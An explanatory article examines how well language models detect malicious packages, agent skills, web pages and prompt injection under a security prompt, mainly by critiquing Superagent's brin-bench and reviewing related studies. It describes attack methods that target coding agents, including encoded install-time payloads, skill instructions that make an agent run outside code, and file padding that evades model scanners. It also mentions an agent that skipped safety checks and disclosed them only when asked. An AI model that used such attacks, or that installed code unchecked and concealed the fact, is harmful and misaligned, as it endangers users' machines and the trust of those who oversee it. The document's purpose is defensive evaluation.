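# Can frontier language models reliably detect security threats when a system prompt tells them to look?

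## What is the model asked to do, and what would count as reliable?

A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that generates text in response to text. The better models can also read and write code, so developers run them as coding agents. In a coding agent, the model plans a job, edits files, runs commands and fetches whatever else the job needs. Much of what an agent fetches comes from strangers. It may be a web page, a package (a bundle of reusable code that anyone can publish to a public repository such as PyPI, the main one for Python), or an agent skill (an installable bundle of written instructions for the agent). A few of these artifacts are designed to steal passwords or take over the machine.

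Malware scanners have existed for decades, and the simplest kind compares files with fingerprints of known malware. *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (Vu, Newman and Meyers, 2022) points out that this method does not carry over to new samples, even when they closely resemble old ones. A language model can instead read the artifact itself, without a fingerprint, under a security-focused system prompt. This prompt is a set of standing instructions, placed before the artifact, that tells the model to look for threats. Researchers and security companies now test how often frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given time, judge artifacts correctly.

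### One package, one verdict

Suppose an agent has to add a progress bar to a script and chooses a package whose name differs by one letter from a popular one. Before the install command runs, a model receives the package's files and must label the package safe or dangerous. Nearly all of the code is copied unchanged from the popular package. But setup.py, which Python can execute during installation, has one extra line that decodes a string of apparently random letters and runs the result as an operating system command. That command connects to a stranger's server and lets the server control the machine. Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, show how to write such a line in three encodings, all with the same effect.

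If the model answers "safe", the attack succeeds during installation, before the agent has used any of the package's functions. But reading only setup.py would not be enough, because just 35 of the 92 malicious packages that Montaruli and colleagues caught on PyPI had the harmful code there. The rest had it in files that run later.

Superagent's *Frontier models miss 57% of threats in agent context* used essentially this task. The model received raw content and a security-focused system prompt, and gave a verdict on the content alone. The verdict was single-pass, meaning that the model read the content once and answered once, without tools or a second check. Claude Opus 4.6 missed 57% of the threats that Superagent's own scanner had flagged.

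The package in the example is malicious, meaning that somebody made it to do harm. Vulnerable code has an unintentional flaw that someone else could exploit. A model can detect malicious code by inferring its purpose, but to detect a vulnerability it has to work out whether an attack would succeed. AWS's *The state of AI for security* has a good example of how the second task goes wrong. A web service takes text from a user and passes it to a database separately from the query. This prevents SQL injection, an attack in which the user's text changes the query. A model that only notices the familiar pattern of user text being used in a database query flags this safe code.

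Harmless code can look malicious. *MalGuard* (2025) reports that its detector for PyPI packages produced 31 false alarms in a live trial. Twenty-five were test demos that users had uploaded, with many calls that fetch web addresses and launch programs. The other six were pranks, including one that pops up "Crazy Thursday" messages. None did harm. A developer might not mind a warning about a prank package, but each package still has to be labeled either malicious or benign.

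Searching for a threat is also different from noticing one during other work. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), a coding agent installed a misspelled package without checking it, and listed the checks it had skipped only when the researchers asked. A test with a security-focused system prompt measures how well a model searches. A good score would not show that the same model notices the extra line in setup.py while working on a progress bar.

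### Recall, false positives and precision

Suppose a tester gives a model 1,000 packages, half malicious and half safe, and counts the verdicts:

| | Model flags it | Model passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Safe | 50 | 450 | 500 |

Recall is the share of real threats that the model flags, here 450 of 500, or 90%. The miss rate is the other 10%. The false positive rate is the share of safe artifacts that the model flags, here 50 of 500, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged artifacts that are real threats. Here, 450 of the 500 flagged packages are malicious, so precision is 90%.

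Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is also 90%, but it is the least trustworthy figure. A model that flags everything catches all 500 malicious packages, wrongly flags all 500 safe ones, and still scores 50%, as AWS notes about its own balanced test. If only 1% of packages are malicious, a model that flags nothing is 99% accurate.

Real piles do contain few threats. The share of all artifacts met in use that are real threats is the base rate, and precision depends on it heavily. Write $p$ for the base rate, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false positive rate, and let $N$ artifacts arrive. Then $Np$ of them are threats, of which the model flags $rNp$. The remaining $N(1-p)$ are safe, and the model flags $fN(1-p)$ of those. Precision is the first group of alarms divided by all alarms, and $N$ cancels:

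$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

This is Bayes' theorem applied to alarms. Keep the model from the table, with $r$ = 90% and $f$ = 10%, and change only the base rate:

| Base rate | Threats per 100,000 artifacts | Threats flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 45,000 | 5,000 | 90% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 9,900 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 9,990 | 0.9% |

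At a base rate of 1%, about 8% of alarms are real. At 0.1%, fewer than one in a hundred are, even though the model is no worse. For half of its alarms to be real with recall still at 90%, the model would need a false positive rate of about 0.9% at the 1% base rate and 0.09% at the 0.1% base rate.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made this argument about systems that monitor computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so that $p$ is 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false positive rate, cutting recall to 70% lowered that share only to 58%. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is the main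 limit on such a system, and he expected an operator who sees mostly false alarms to learn to ignore all of them.

Security researchers have known about the base-rate fallacy for a quarter of a century, but *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that it still affects detectors built on machine learning. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) show that even a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches, if there is one attack per hundred harmless events. They recommend precision and recall for rare events, but warn that precision is misleading when threats are more common in the test set than in real life. This warning matters for nearly every test of a language model. If half the packages in a test set are malware, the measured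 precision applies only where half of all packages are malware.

### Threshold and discrimination

A model may miss threats because it can't tell them from safe artifacts, or because it can tell them apart but has a high threshold for flagging anything.

If each artifact gets a suspicion score, safe artifacts will mostly score low and malicious ones will tend to score higher. The scores will overlap, because a legitimate installer that downloads a file looks much like a malicious one. The decision threshold is the score above which an artifact is flagged. Recall is the share of malicious artifacts that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of safe artifacts that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, but it doesn't change discrimination, which is how far apart the scores of safe and malicious artifacts are.

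The picture comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply it to language models that must decide whether to act, and use the standard measure of discrimination:

$$d' = z(r) - z(f)$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. $z(50\%)$ is 0, $z(90\%)$ is about 1.28 and $z(10\%)$ is about −1.28, so the model in the first table has a $d'$ of 2.56. A simpler measure is Youden's $J$, which is recall minus the false positive rate. For the same model, $J$ is 0.80. A model that flags everything, or flags at random, has a $J$ of 0.

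Three settings of the line for one pair of hills show how much $d'$ leaves open:

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | $d'$ | $J$ | Precision at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 99% | 40% | 2.6 | 0.59 | 2% |
| Middle | 90% | 10% | 2.6 | 0.80 | 8% |
| Strict | 60% | 1% | 2.6 | 0.59 | 38% |

All three have the same discrimination but behave in clearly different ways in use. Dong and colleagues found the same pattern in two real models on a test of when to call an external tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly equal balanced accuracy (the average of the scores on the two kinds of example), at 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it most of the time, often wrongly.

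Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, argues that a model with poor discrimination needs better training data or a better design, while one with a badly placed threshold needs only recalibration. An improved score does not show whether discrimination or the threshold has changed. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which studies a model that assesses damaged buildings, points out that when a test contains many dangerous cases, a looser threshold can raise both recall and accuracy without improving discrimination. A security prompt that raises recall may only have loosened the threshold, so recall has to be reported with the false positive rate.

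The threshold also depends on the prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports experiments in which models judged whether texts were written by AI, while the share of AI texts stated in the prompt varied from 20% to 80%. The threshold moved in 48 of 72 comparisons, always towards answering "AI". In the other 24, the models gave almost every text the same answer whatever share the prompt stated. This task is very different from detecting malware, but the result is a reason to treat any measured miss rate as specific to the model and prompt tested.

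The formula for $d'$ assumes that both hills are equally wide. Cacioli tested three small open models on factual questions and found unequal widths in all 42 conditions. When the widths differ, $d'$ changes as the threshold moves. A test that records only safe or dangerous yields a single pair of recall and false positive rate, which is too little to show whether the widths differ. Graded suspicion scores would yield several pairs.

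### What a defender can tolerate

In 2022, Vu and colleagues, who worked at Chainguard, a company that sells software supply-chain security, interviewed two people from the PyPI maintainer community and one academic researcher. An administrator would spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports, at roughly a minute per alert. Each week, about 20,000 new releases arrived and administrators took down about 20 malicious packages, which puts the base rate of known malware near 0.1%. Reviewing the real malware alone would therefore take the full 20 minutes. The interviewees called a false positive rate of even 0.01% unacceptably high. The figures come from only three interviews and are four years old, but they are consistent with PyPI's experience of a malware scanner it had from 2020, which administrators switched off two years later because of its false alarms.

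Montaruli and colleagues, from SAP, the security company Endor Labs and the research school EURECOM, built a detector with these constraints in mind. It is not a language model. It combines many decision trees over counted features of a package, such as sensitive function calls and encoded strings, and its threshold can sit at whatever false positive rate the user wants. They ran it on 37 days of live PyPI releases in spring 2025, about 92,000 of them, with the threshold at 0.1%. It caught 92 of 216 malicious releases, or 43%, and raised 81 false alarms. They also worked out the results at other settings (the last column is arithmetic from their counts):

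| False positive rate setting | Caught, of 216 | False alarms in 37 days | Precision | All alerts per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 196 | 9,152 | 2.1% | about 1,770 |
| 1% | 180 | 781 | 18.7% | about 180 |
| 0.1% | 92 | 81 | 53.2% | about 33 |
| 0.05% | 77 | 35 | 68.8% | about 21 |

The first row is a real instance of the worked example, with recall of 91%, a false positive rate of 10%, and one real threat in every 48 alarms. Accuracy is nearly useless here. At the 0.1% setting it was 99.78%, but the detector still made 205 errors, and a program that flagged nothing would have made 216.

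Montaruli and colleagues write that the 0.1% setting fits the maintainers' time budget because the false alarms take about 15 minutes a week. But maintainers also have to open the real alerts, and all the alerts together take about 33 minutes. Cutting that to roughly 20 minutes requires the 0.05% setting, where the detector misses almost two thirds of the malware. Even 0.05% is five times the rate that the interviewees had already rejected.

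Recall may also be somewhat overstated in all four rows. The labels came from public databases of malicious packages and a manual check of packages the detectors flagged, so malware that escaped both counts as safe. The problem is worse in *MalGuard*'s trial on 64,348 live PyPI packages. It flagged 144, and reviewers confirmed 113 as malicious, for a precision of 78%. Reviewers checked only the flagged packages, so the trial does not measure how much malware was missed.

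The detector's figures also show that the summary measures can mislead. $J$ is highest at the 1% setting because it gives a percentage point of false positive rate the same weight as a percentage point of recall, but on PyPI each point of false positive rate means about 170 false alarms a week. $d'$ is 2.6 at the 10% setting and 3.4 at the 1% setting, although the detector is the same.

A version of the detector reached 95% recall at a 1% false positive rate on a benchmark with roughly equal numbers of malicious and safe packages, but recall at the same setting was about 69% on an earlier live stream of PyPI packages. The precision formula corrects for a changed base rate, but not for malware that is harder to recognise than the malware in the test.

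A defender with fewer packages to monitor can tolerate a much looser threshold. Over the same 37 days, Montaruli and colleagues also monitored the 1,596 releases that a multinational software company depended on. The threshold that produced 9,152 false alarms on PyPI produced 46 here, a little over one a day. No attack hit those packages in that time, so they could not measure recall. AWS proposes rates below 10% for both false positives and misses as a minimum for production use. That could be workable for a security team with a short list of dependencies. At PyPI's volume, a 10% false positive rate would mean around 2,000 false alarms a week, or 33 hours of triage.

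A reliable guard has high recall at a false positive rate its users can tolerate, given the base rate of threats they face. The rate they can tolerate depends on what happens after an alarm. PyPI's maintainers accept misses because many malicious packages get almost no downloads and outside researchers also report malware. A coding agent about to run setup.py has no such backup. A miss can give an attacker control of the machine. A false alarm stops the job or prompts the developer to click "install anyway", and after enough false alarms the developer will click it without reading.

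## What did the test that found 57% of threats missed measure?

The 57% figure is the share of artifacts flagged by Superagent's scanner, brin, that Claude Opus 4.6 called safe. It comes from brin-bench, a test in which Superagent had the model judge 485 artifacts that brin had already judged. The test treated brin's verdicts as correct, and the company reports no independent check of them.

Superagent says the model misses threats because it is given only the artifact, while brin also uses information such as who published it and how old the account is. The company's own tables support this explanation for fewer than half of the misses.

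### How brin and the model reached their verdicts

Superagent has a commercial interest in the result. In February 2026 it launched brin, a free service that scores whatever an AI agent is about to use. The benchmark post, which Superagent's site index dates to 24 March 2026, presents brin as the remedy for what the model missed. In *Launching brin.sh*, the company's chief executive, Zabihi (2026), argued that restricting an agent makes it less useful, so it is better to leave the agent free and check everything it reads. The company's products also include checks on proposed code changes and limits on what agents can do, according to *Superagent*, a profile on the site of Y Combinator, one of its backers.

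brin gives each artifact a score from 0 to 100 and one of four verdicts: safe, caution, suspicious or malicious. The score combines four dimensions, which Zabihi describes as who published the artifact, how it behaves, what is in it and who else trusts it. Superagent's *brin*, the readme of the scanner's public dataset, has a sample record for express, a popular JavaScript web framework. It gets 95 for identity, 40 for behavior, 100 for content and 30 for graph, and its overall score is 81, which counts as safe. A plain average would be 66, so the dimensions can't all have equal weight, but the readme doesn't give the weights.

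Superagent says it gave Claude Opus 4.6 the full content of each artifact: HTML, registry metadata (a package repository's records about each package), skill definitions, READMEs and contributor profiles. The model ran inside a small isolated virtual machine because the malicious artifacts were real.

The post doesn't include the wording of the prompt, which can change the model's threshold for flagging a threat. It also leaves out how many times the model judged each artifact and whether it could reason at length before answering. It refers readers to a public repository for the full methodology.

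### Few false alarms, many misses

brin had flagged 185 of the 485 artifacts and called the other 300 safe. The model's verdicts split as follows:

| | Model flags it | Model passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by brin | 79 | 106 | 185 |
| Safe according to brin | 4 | 296 | 300 |

Measured against brin, recall is 42.7% and the false positive rate is 1.3%. Precision is 95%, but only because 38% of the test set is flagged artifacts. At the same recall and false positive rate, precision would be about 24% if one artifact in a hundred were a threat, and about 3% if one in a thousand were. Superagent writes that the model "isn't noisy", which may be true for a developer who checks a few artifacts a day but not for a package repository. The company doesn't describe how it chose the 300 safe artifacts. If many were well-known projects like express, they were easy to judge safe, and the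 false positive rate would be higher in real use.

These rates suggest that the model applied a strict threshold. They correspond to a $d'$ of about 2.0. If the suspicion scores of safe and flagged artifacts had equally wide distributions, a model with the same $d'$ but a false positive rate of 10% would catch about 77% of the flagged artifacts instead of 43%. That is a big assumption, and brin-bench can't test it. Still, some of the 106 misses may be artifacts with somewhat high suspicion scores that fell below the threshold.

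The miss rate also varies enormously between kinds of artifact:

| Category | Flagged by brin | Model caught | Model missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories | 18 | 2 | 16 | 89% |
| Packages | 7 | 2 | 5 | 71% |
| Web pages | 50 | 15 | 35 | 70% |
| Domains | 50 | 17 | 33 | 66% |
| Contributors | 10 | 4 | 6 | 60% |
| Skills | 50 | 39 | 11 | 22% |

The 57% miss rate depends on the test's mix of artifact categories. The model missed 22% of threats in skills and 70% in the other categories combined. The mix doesn't reflect what agents encounter in practice, since three of the categories have exactly 50 flagged artifacts each.

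More than half of the flagged artifacts are web pages or domains. Only seven are packages, which are probably what most developers worry about, and all seven come from npm, the main JavaScript repository. Superagent warns that its package and contributor samples are small. With seven cases, the true miss rate for packages could be almost anywhere from a small minority to all of them.

The post doesn't report false positive rates by category, which makes the good result on skills harder to interpret. All four false alarms could have come from skills. The model may be better at recognising dangerous skills, or it may be more likely to flag a skill than a web page, whether or not it is dangerous.

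### Did the model lack information?

Superagent attributes the result on skills to attacks that sit in plain text, where the model can read them. The company writes that "everything else depends on signals the model can't access." Its examples are a domain registered yesterday with a host that tolerates crime, a package published two hours ago from a throwaway account, and a contributor who was inactive for six months and then began sending code to popular projects. A model that reads only the artifact would have trouble with all of these.

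The company also recorded which of brin's dimensions drove each of the 185 detections, so its explanation can be tested. In the table below, the counts of caught and missed artifacts come from the percentages it published:

| Dimension | What brin examines | Detections it drove | Model caught | Model missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | Dependencies, the risks they bring, shared maintainers | 5 | 0 | 5 |
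| Identity | Publisher reputation, domain age, signs of ownership | 49 | 15 | 34 |
| Behavior | Actions at run time, network calls, install scripts | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Content | Source code, prompt text, instructions | 121 | 60 | 61 |

According to Superagent, the model had "zero visibility" into every dimension except content. Graph, identity or behavior provided the deciding signal in 64 detections, and the model missed 45 of them. In the other 61 misses (58% of all 106), the deciding signal was in the content, so even perfect information about the other dimensions would not have prevented them. The model caught just under half of the cases where content was decisive.

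Graph signals, which the model was least able to see, hardly affected the total because they accounted for only five detections. In August, Superagent's *changelog* (2026) introduced a later product, Context Guardrails, which scores identity, behavior and content but not graph signals.

The model also caught 19 of the 64 artifacts that brin had flagged for reasons other than their content, although the company claims in its post that classification from content alone catches about half the threats in the content "and nothing else". One likely reason is that the other dimensions overlap with what the model could read. Its input included registry metadata, which brin's identity check also uses. A fake domain name is also visible to anyone who knows the real one.

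A third table breaks the results down by type of threat. The types add up to 257, more than the 185 flagged artifacts, so some artifacts carry several labels. The counts in the last column again come from the published percentages:

| Threat | What it means | Count | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklisted entity | On a list of known bad sites or accounts | 22 | 22 (100%) |
| TLS failure | No working encrypted connection, often a dead site | 4 | 4 (100%) |
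| Install attack | Harm during installation | 5 | 4 (80%) |
| Credential harvesting | Collecting passwords or access keys | 5 | 4 (80%) |
| Encoded payload | Harmful code disguised by an encoding | 26 | 20 (77%) |
| Phishing | A fake page or message that tricks people | 46 | 31 (67%) |
| Exfiltration | Sending private data to an outsider | 103 | 63 (61%) |
| Cloaking | Showing different content to different visitors | 8 | 4 (50%) |
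| Typosquat | A name that imitates a well-known one | 21 | 9 (43%) |
| Prompt injection | Text that gives the agent hostile instructions | 17 | 7 (41%) |

The first two rows fit the company's explanation very well. A model can't know that a domain is on a blocklist it has never seen, and it missed all 22. But blocklisted entities and TLS failures account for at most 26 of the 106 misses. (It is also debatable whether a dead website is a threat that a model ought to catch.)

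The model missed 20 of 26 encoded payloads, and the explanation fits these much less well. Superagent lists them among the common attacks that need outside context to catch, but an encoded payload is part of the artifact, like the encoded string in setup.py. A reader might fail to decode the string but doesn't need a reputation database to notice that a program is hiding a command.

Superagent writes that the model doesn't spot a package that mimics a popular library and comes from a two-day-old account. But in Superagent's table, the model caught 12 of 21 typosquats, its second-best result for any threat type. At least 14 of the 21 must have been something other than packages, because brin flagged only seven packages in all.

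Even Superagent's explanation of why the model did well on skills is incomplete. Superagent attributes the result to prompt injection in plain text, but the model caught only 10 threats with that label in the whole test, so at most 10 of the 39 skills it caught had the label. The model must have recognised something else in the other 29 or more.

### What could explain the 61 content misses

The simplest explanation is that the model was given the evidence and misjudged it. That would be worse for anyone relying on a security prompt than Superagent's explanation, because a reputation lookup wouldn't fix it.

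Another possibility is that the model didn't get all the content that brin examined. brin's content dimension includes source code, but Superagent's list of what the model received doesn't, and for repositories it mentions only READMEs. brin checks repositories for hostile instructions in agent configuration files, malicious commits and compromised dependencies, which a README would rarely reveal. If the list is complete, catching 2 of 18 repositories is very weak evidence of how well the model detects threats. This gap can't explain all 61 content misses, though. The model missed 21 repositories and packages, so at least 40 of the misses were in other categories. Some of those may have been cloaked pages, where the HTML that reached the model could differ from what brin examined, but only eight artifacts are labeled as cloaked.

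The last possibility is that brin was wrong. According to Pkg Stats' *brin*, a listing of the scanner's command-line tool, a scan first checks identity and registry metadata, then runs static analysis (an automated inspection of code without running it), and then uses a language model, which the listing doesn't name, to look for threats. The final score also includes the graph analysis. Some of brin's content verdicts may therefore come from a language model, so some of the 61 misses may be two language models disagreeing about the same text, and the test doesn't show which was right.

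Superagent also doesn't say whether artifacts with the verdict "caution" counted as flagged. In SkillsMP's *brin-check*, a copy of the instructions that agents follow when they use brin, "caution" means "generally safe" with concerns to review. Its sample output gives that verdict, with a score of 65, to requests, one of the most widely used Python packages, though the sample may be invented. If brin-bench counted "caution" as flagged, a model that called such a package safe would have been scored as missing a threat despite agreeing with brin's own advice.

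Suppose that the 79 artifacts flagged by both were real threats, and that some of the 106 misses were brin's false alarms. Removing the false alarms lowers the miss rate as follows:

| brin's false alarms among the 106 | Real threats | Missed by the model | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 185 | 106 | 57% |
| 27 | 158 | 79 | 50% |
| 61 | 124 | 45 | 36% |
| 87 | 98 | 19 | 19% |

The third row shows the result if brin was wrong about every content miss. The company's explanation would then cover all the remaining misses, but the headline miss rate would be 36% instead of 57%. The rate would fall below 20% only if more than four in five of the misses were false alarms by brin, which seems unlikely for a scanner that people use. The finding that the model misses many threats is therefore fairly robust to labeling errors, at least for this mix of artifacts, but the exact percentage isn't.

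Superagent acknowledges that the test can't detect threats that both systems miss. Any real threat among the 296 artifacts that both called safe is an uncounted miss and would raise the miss rate. The four "false alarms" could also be threats that only the model caught. The test can't show that brin is better than the model, because brin would score 100% on it regardless of its accuracy.

### One model under one prompt

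The post's title refers to "frontier models", but Superagent tested only Claude Opus 4.6. Another model might have a different threshold, better discrimination, or both. Even the same model can make the opposite error on another task. In a separate 2026 test on source code, it called most of the safe code vulnerable.

Superagent also didn't report results from a second prompt or repeated runs. Both can matter with this model. ZeroPath, a security vendor, gave it 435 C functions with known vulnerabilities under four combinations of prompt and tools. The model found up to a quarter of them, depending on the combination, with many false positives, and its results varied from run to run. Finding flaws in C code differs from judging web pages and skills, so ZeroPath's numbers don't apply to Superagent's test. But a miss rate from a single prompt could easily be several percentage points too high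 or too low.

The most important missing comparison is with Claude Opus 4.6 without the security instruction. Superagent's result can't show whether the instruction helped. Recall might have been 10% without it, which would mean the instruction helped a great deal, or it might have been 43% anyway. Superagent could have found out by running the same 485 artifacts under a neutral prompt that asked for the same safe-or-dangerous verdict, and reporting the false positive rate for both runs.

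## How well do models recognise malicious packages and agent skills?

brin-bench was small, and a scanner supplied its labels. Other tests from 2026 use thousands of packages and skills, and their labels rest mostly on human review or on watching the artifact run. The results range from nearly perfect to worse than flagging everything, partly because the tests measure different things. A bare model gets a prompt and the artifact, and answers. A product built around a model also decides which files the model reads, what other evidence it gets and which answers raise an alarm. Two products with the same model inside can differ by 49 percentage points in recall, so a product's score is a poor guide to the ability of its model.

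### How packages and skills attack

An npm package's install scripts run during installation with the developer's privileges, as setup.py does on PyPI. In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) found malicious install scripts in 72% of the 6,420 malicious package versions they studied. In 21%, the install scripts were the only malicious part. Other malware acts later, when a program loads or calls the package. The usual attack simply collects details such as the machine's name and user name and sends them to the attacker's server. About 80% of the malicious versions used no techniques to evade detection.

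A skill can attack through its scripts, its instructions or both, because an agent reads the instructions when a user's request fits the skill and then runs whatever code they call for. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, describe a calculator skill whose script opens a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider run commands on the machine. Apart from the address, the code is the same as in a malicious PyPI package. Another skill, for Google Workspace, needs no malicious script because the "Prerequisites" section of its instructions tells the agent to download and run a program from an outside address. In a mixed attack, the instructions tell the agent to save a file or a setting that a script then uses to do the damage, so neither part has to look fully malicious alone.

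### Thirteen bare models on Python packages

*An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models could tell if a package's code was malicious. Twelve were open models with 4 to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The other was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from April 2025, which is now well behind the frontier. The researchers tried five kinds of prompt: a plain question (zero-shot), a question with solved examples (few-shot), and three that make the model reason in steps or compare several lines of reasoning.

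They report the $F_1$ score, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A perfect detector scores 1. Like precision, $F_1$ depends on how common threats are in the test.

GPT-4.1 averaged 0.99 across its prompts and settings, and the open models averaged between 0.40 and 0.70. The full collection of 370 malicious and 3,700 safe packages was too expensive to run, so all these scores come from ten malicious files and 93 safe ones. A model that misses a quarter of malicious packages would still catch all ten about 6% of the time, and one that wrongly flags 3% of safe packages would clear all 93 about as often. Roughly 0.1% of packages on PyPI are malicious, so a 3% false positive rate there would make about 97 of every 100 alarms false. Even a perfect score on this test therefore doesn't show that a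 model is usable on PyPI.

The safe packages were also unusually short. Ryan and colleagues chose the shortest ones with at least 20 lines, to match the size of the malware. None had more than 260 lines, while the median in the collection they drew from was 288. The packages are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

Most of the models erred by flagging safe files, the opposite of Claude Opus 4.6's error in brin-bench. Recall fell below 50% in 1.6% of the combinations of model, prompt and temperature (a setting for how random the answers are), while precision fell below 50% in 51% of them. A model that catches all ten malicious files with precision below 50% has also flagged at least 11 of the 93 safe ones, or 12%.

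Scores depended heavily on the kind of prompt. When the prompt included solved examples, 11 of the 13 models scored between 0.14 and 0.22. A program that flagged all 103 files would score 0.18 (Ryan and colleagues give 0.14, which doesn't match their own counts). Gemma 4, an open model with about 31 billion parameters, scored a perfect 1.0 when asked the plain question and 0.15 when prompted to explore several branches of reasoning.

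### Naming what is wrong with a package

Ryan and colleagues also asked the models to explain what made a package malicious by choosing from 47 indicators in seven categories. The indicators include running a shell command and sending data to an outsider. The test used all 370 malicious packages and no safe ones, and its labels tie each indicator to specific lines of code.

| Task | Mean $F_1$ with each model's best settings |
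|---|---|
| Call the package malicious or safe | 0.91 |
| Name the category of malicious behavior | 0.75 |
| Name the specific indicators | 0.52 |

A model can reach a verdict from one convincing indicator, but it must find all of them to explain the verdict fully, and a typical package had eight or nine. Averaged over all settings, the models missed 59% of the indicators. They named exactly the right set in 0.3% of responses. In 74%, they named some real indicators, missed others and reported some that weren't there.

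The models missed 29% of shell commands, which are visible in the code, but 75% of typosquats, which a reader can recognise only by knowing the popular package whose name they imitate. Some of the errors counted against the models were mistakes in the labels. For one package, the label listed a reverse shell that was commented out, while the model reported a different command that did run.

A wrong explanation matters less when a system blocks packages automatically than when a person reviews them. PyPI's administrators have about a minute per alert, so if the model points them to the wrong lines, they have to find the real problem themselves or dismiss a correct alarm. Ryan and colleagues recommend using models to pick out suspicious packages for human review, but not to explain what a package does.

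### Products around one model on npm

The npm study covers far more packages, but it tests products. Guo and colleagues ran 11 detectors, some in several versions, on 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 of the most downloaded packages. To build the malicious set, the researchers collected 9,551 versions from research datasets and security advisories, then removed duplicates and the placeholders that npm leaves where it has deleted malware. Three experts reviewed the remaining 7,787 in about 287 hours of work and rejected 1,367, or almost 18%, as not shown to be malicious. A test using the public labels unchanged would have counted many correct "safe" verdicts as misses.

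The table gives a selection of the detectors. The false positive rates are arithmetic from the published figures.

| Detector | How it works | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, tracing mode | Runs the package and records what it does | 95.5% | 64% |
| IntelGuard | GPT-4.1 mini, with examples of known malware | 93.8% | 1.5% |
| GuardDog | Fixed rules about code and metadata | 89.9% | 2.5% |
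| SAP, XGBoost version | Machine learning on counted features | 83.5% | 4.3% |
| ProfMal | Machine learning on a map of the package's behavior | 77.4% | 1.7% |
| GENIE | Fixed rules that trace data through the code | 46.1% | 0.1% |
| SocketAI | GPT-4.1 mini, in three rounds with self-criticism | 44.4% | 0.7% |

Excluding Packj, which raises a very large number of false alarms, the products with the best and worst recall in this table use the same small model. SocketAI asks the model for a report on the code, then a critique of that report, then a final version. IntelGuard first searches a knowledge base, built from more than 8,000 threat reports, for malware that resembles the code, then asks the model to judge the code against those cases.

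Guo and colleagues attribute the whole gap to how each product presents evidence to the model, but their account of SocketAI suggests other causes as well. SocketAI reads at most 20 files per package, so it never saw some of the malicious code, and many malicious packages had suspicion scores just below its alarm threshold. Lowering the threshold would help only somewhat, because SocketAI is worse at separating malicious packages from safe ones, with a $d'$ of about 2.3 against 3.7 for IntelGuard. At IntelGuard's false positive rate, it would catch about 55% of the malware, assuming the suspicion scores of safe and malicious packages are equally spread out.

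Two other details make the comparison less reliable. SocketAI's code isn't public, so the researchers rebuilt it from its published description, and they warn that Socket's own service may do better. And if IntelGuard's threat reports describe some of the test packages, IntelGuard may have recognised those packages instead of judging them.

GuardDog, which uses no language model, caught 90% of the malicious packages. It took 2.6 seconds per package, compared with 146 seconds for SocketAI. GuardDog may have had a slight advantage, because the experts who checked the labels looked at the lines that it and one other tested tool had flagged.

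Even IntelGuard would produce mostly false alarms on a whole repository. If 0.1% of packages were malicious, about 6% of its alarms would be real. The share would be about the same for SocketAI, which raises roughly half as many false alarms but also catches roughly half as many malicious packages. The true figures could be better, since popular packages tend to set off more false alarms than ordinary ones.

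### Newer small models with a plain question

Newer models without any product around them did much better than the rebuilt SocketAI. In *CASHEWS*, Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 nano, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, three cheap current models. The researchers all work with Socket, which sells package scanning and paid for the research. In their zero-shot prompt, they asked the model only to rate how malicious a JavaScript file is, from 0 to 1, and how confident it is. They set the alarm threshold at 0.5.

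The test has 4,884 files from npm packages published between January 2025 and July 2026, half of them malicious. On the original files, the models did as follows:

| Model | Missed, all files | False positive rate, all files | Missed, large files | Missed, large files after preprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7.2% | 0.5% | 36.7% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.3% | 0.0% | 34.9% | 19.3% |
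| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 11.5% | 0.0% | 34.3% | 15.7% |

There were 512 large files, each with more than 25,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads. About 30% of them were too long for the models to read at all, and the researchers counted these as safe because nobody could check them all by hand. On the remaining, smaller files, GPT-5.6 Luna missed only about 5%.

An attacker can make a file long on purpose. In June 2026, a compromised version of ai-sdk-ollama, a package with over 100,000 weekly downloads, hid its malicious code in a list of 1.3 million numbers. CASHEWS, the preprocessor the paper is named after, shortens such files before they reach the model. It decodes disguised code, separates bundled libraries, drops code that seems unrelated to any sensitive operation and abbreviates very long strings and lists. If the file is still too long, the model gets only the three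 most suspicious parts.

In one case, during a longer procedure with several prompts, DeepSeek V4 Flash first mistook a heavily obfuscated file for a legitimate advertising library. After the file was decoded, the model found that it sent system information and license details to a stranger's address, and called it malicious.

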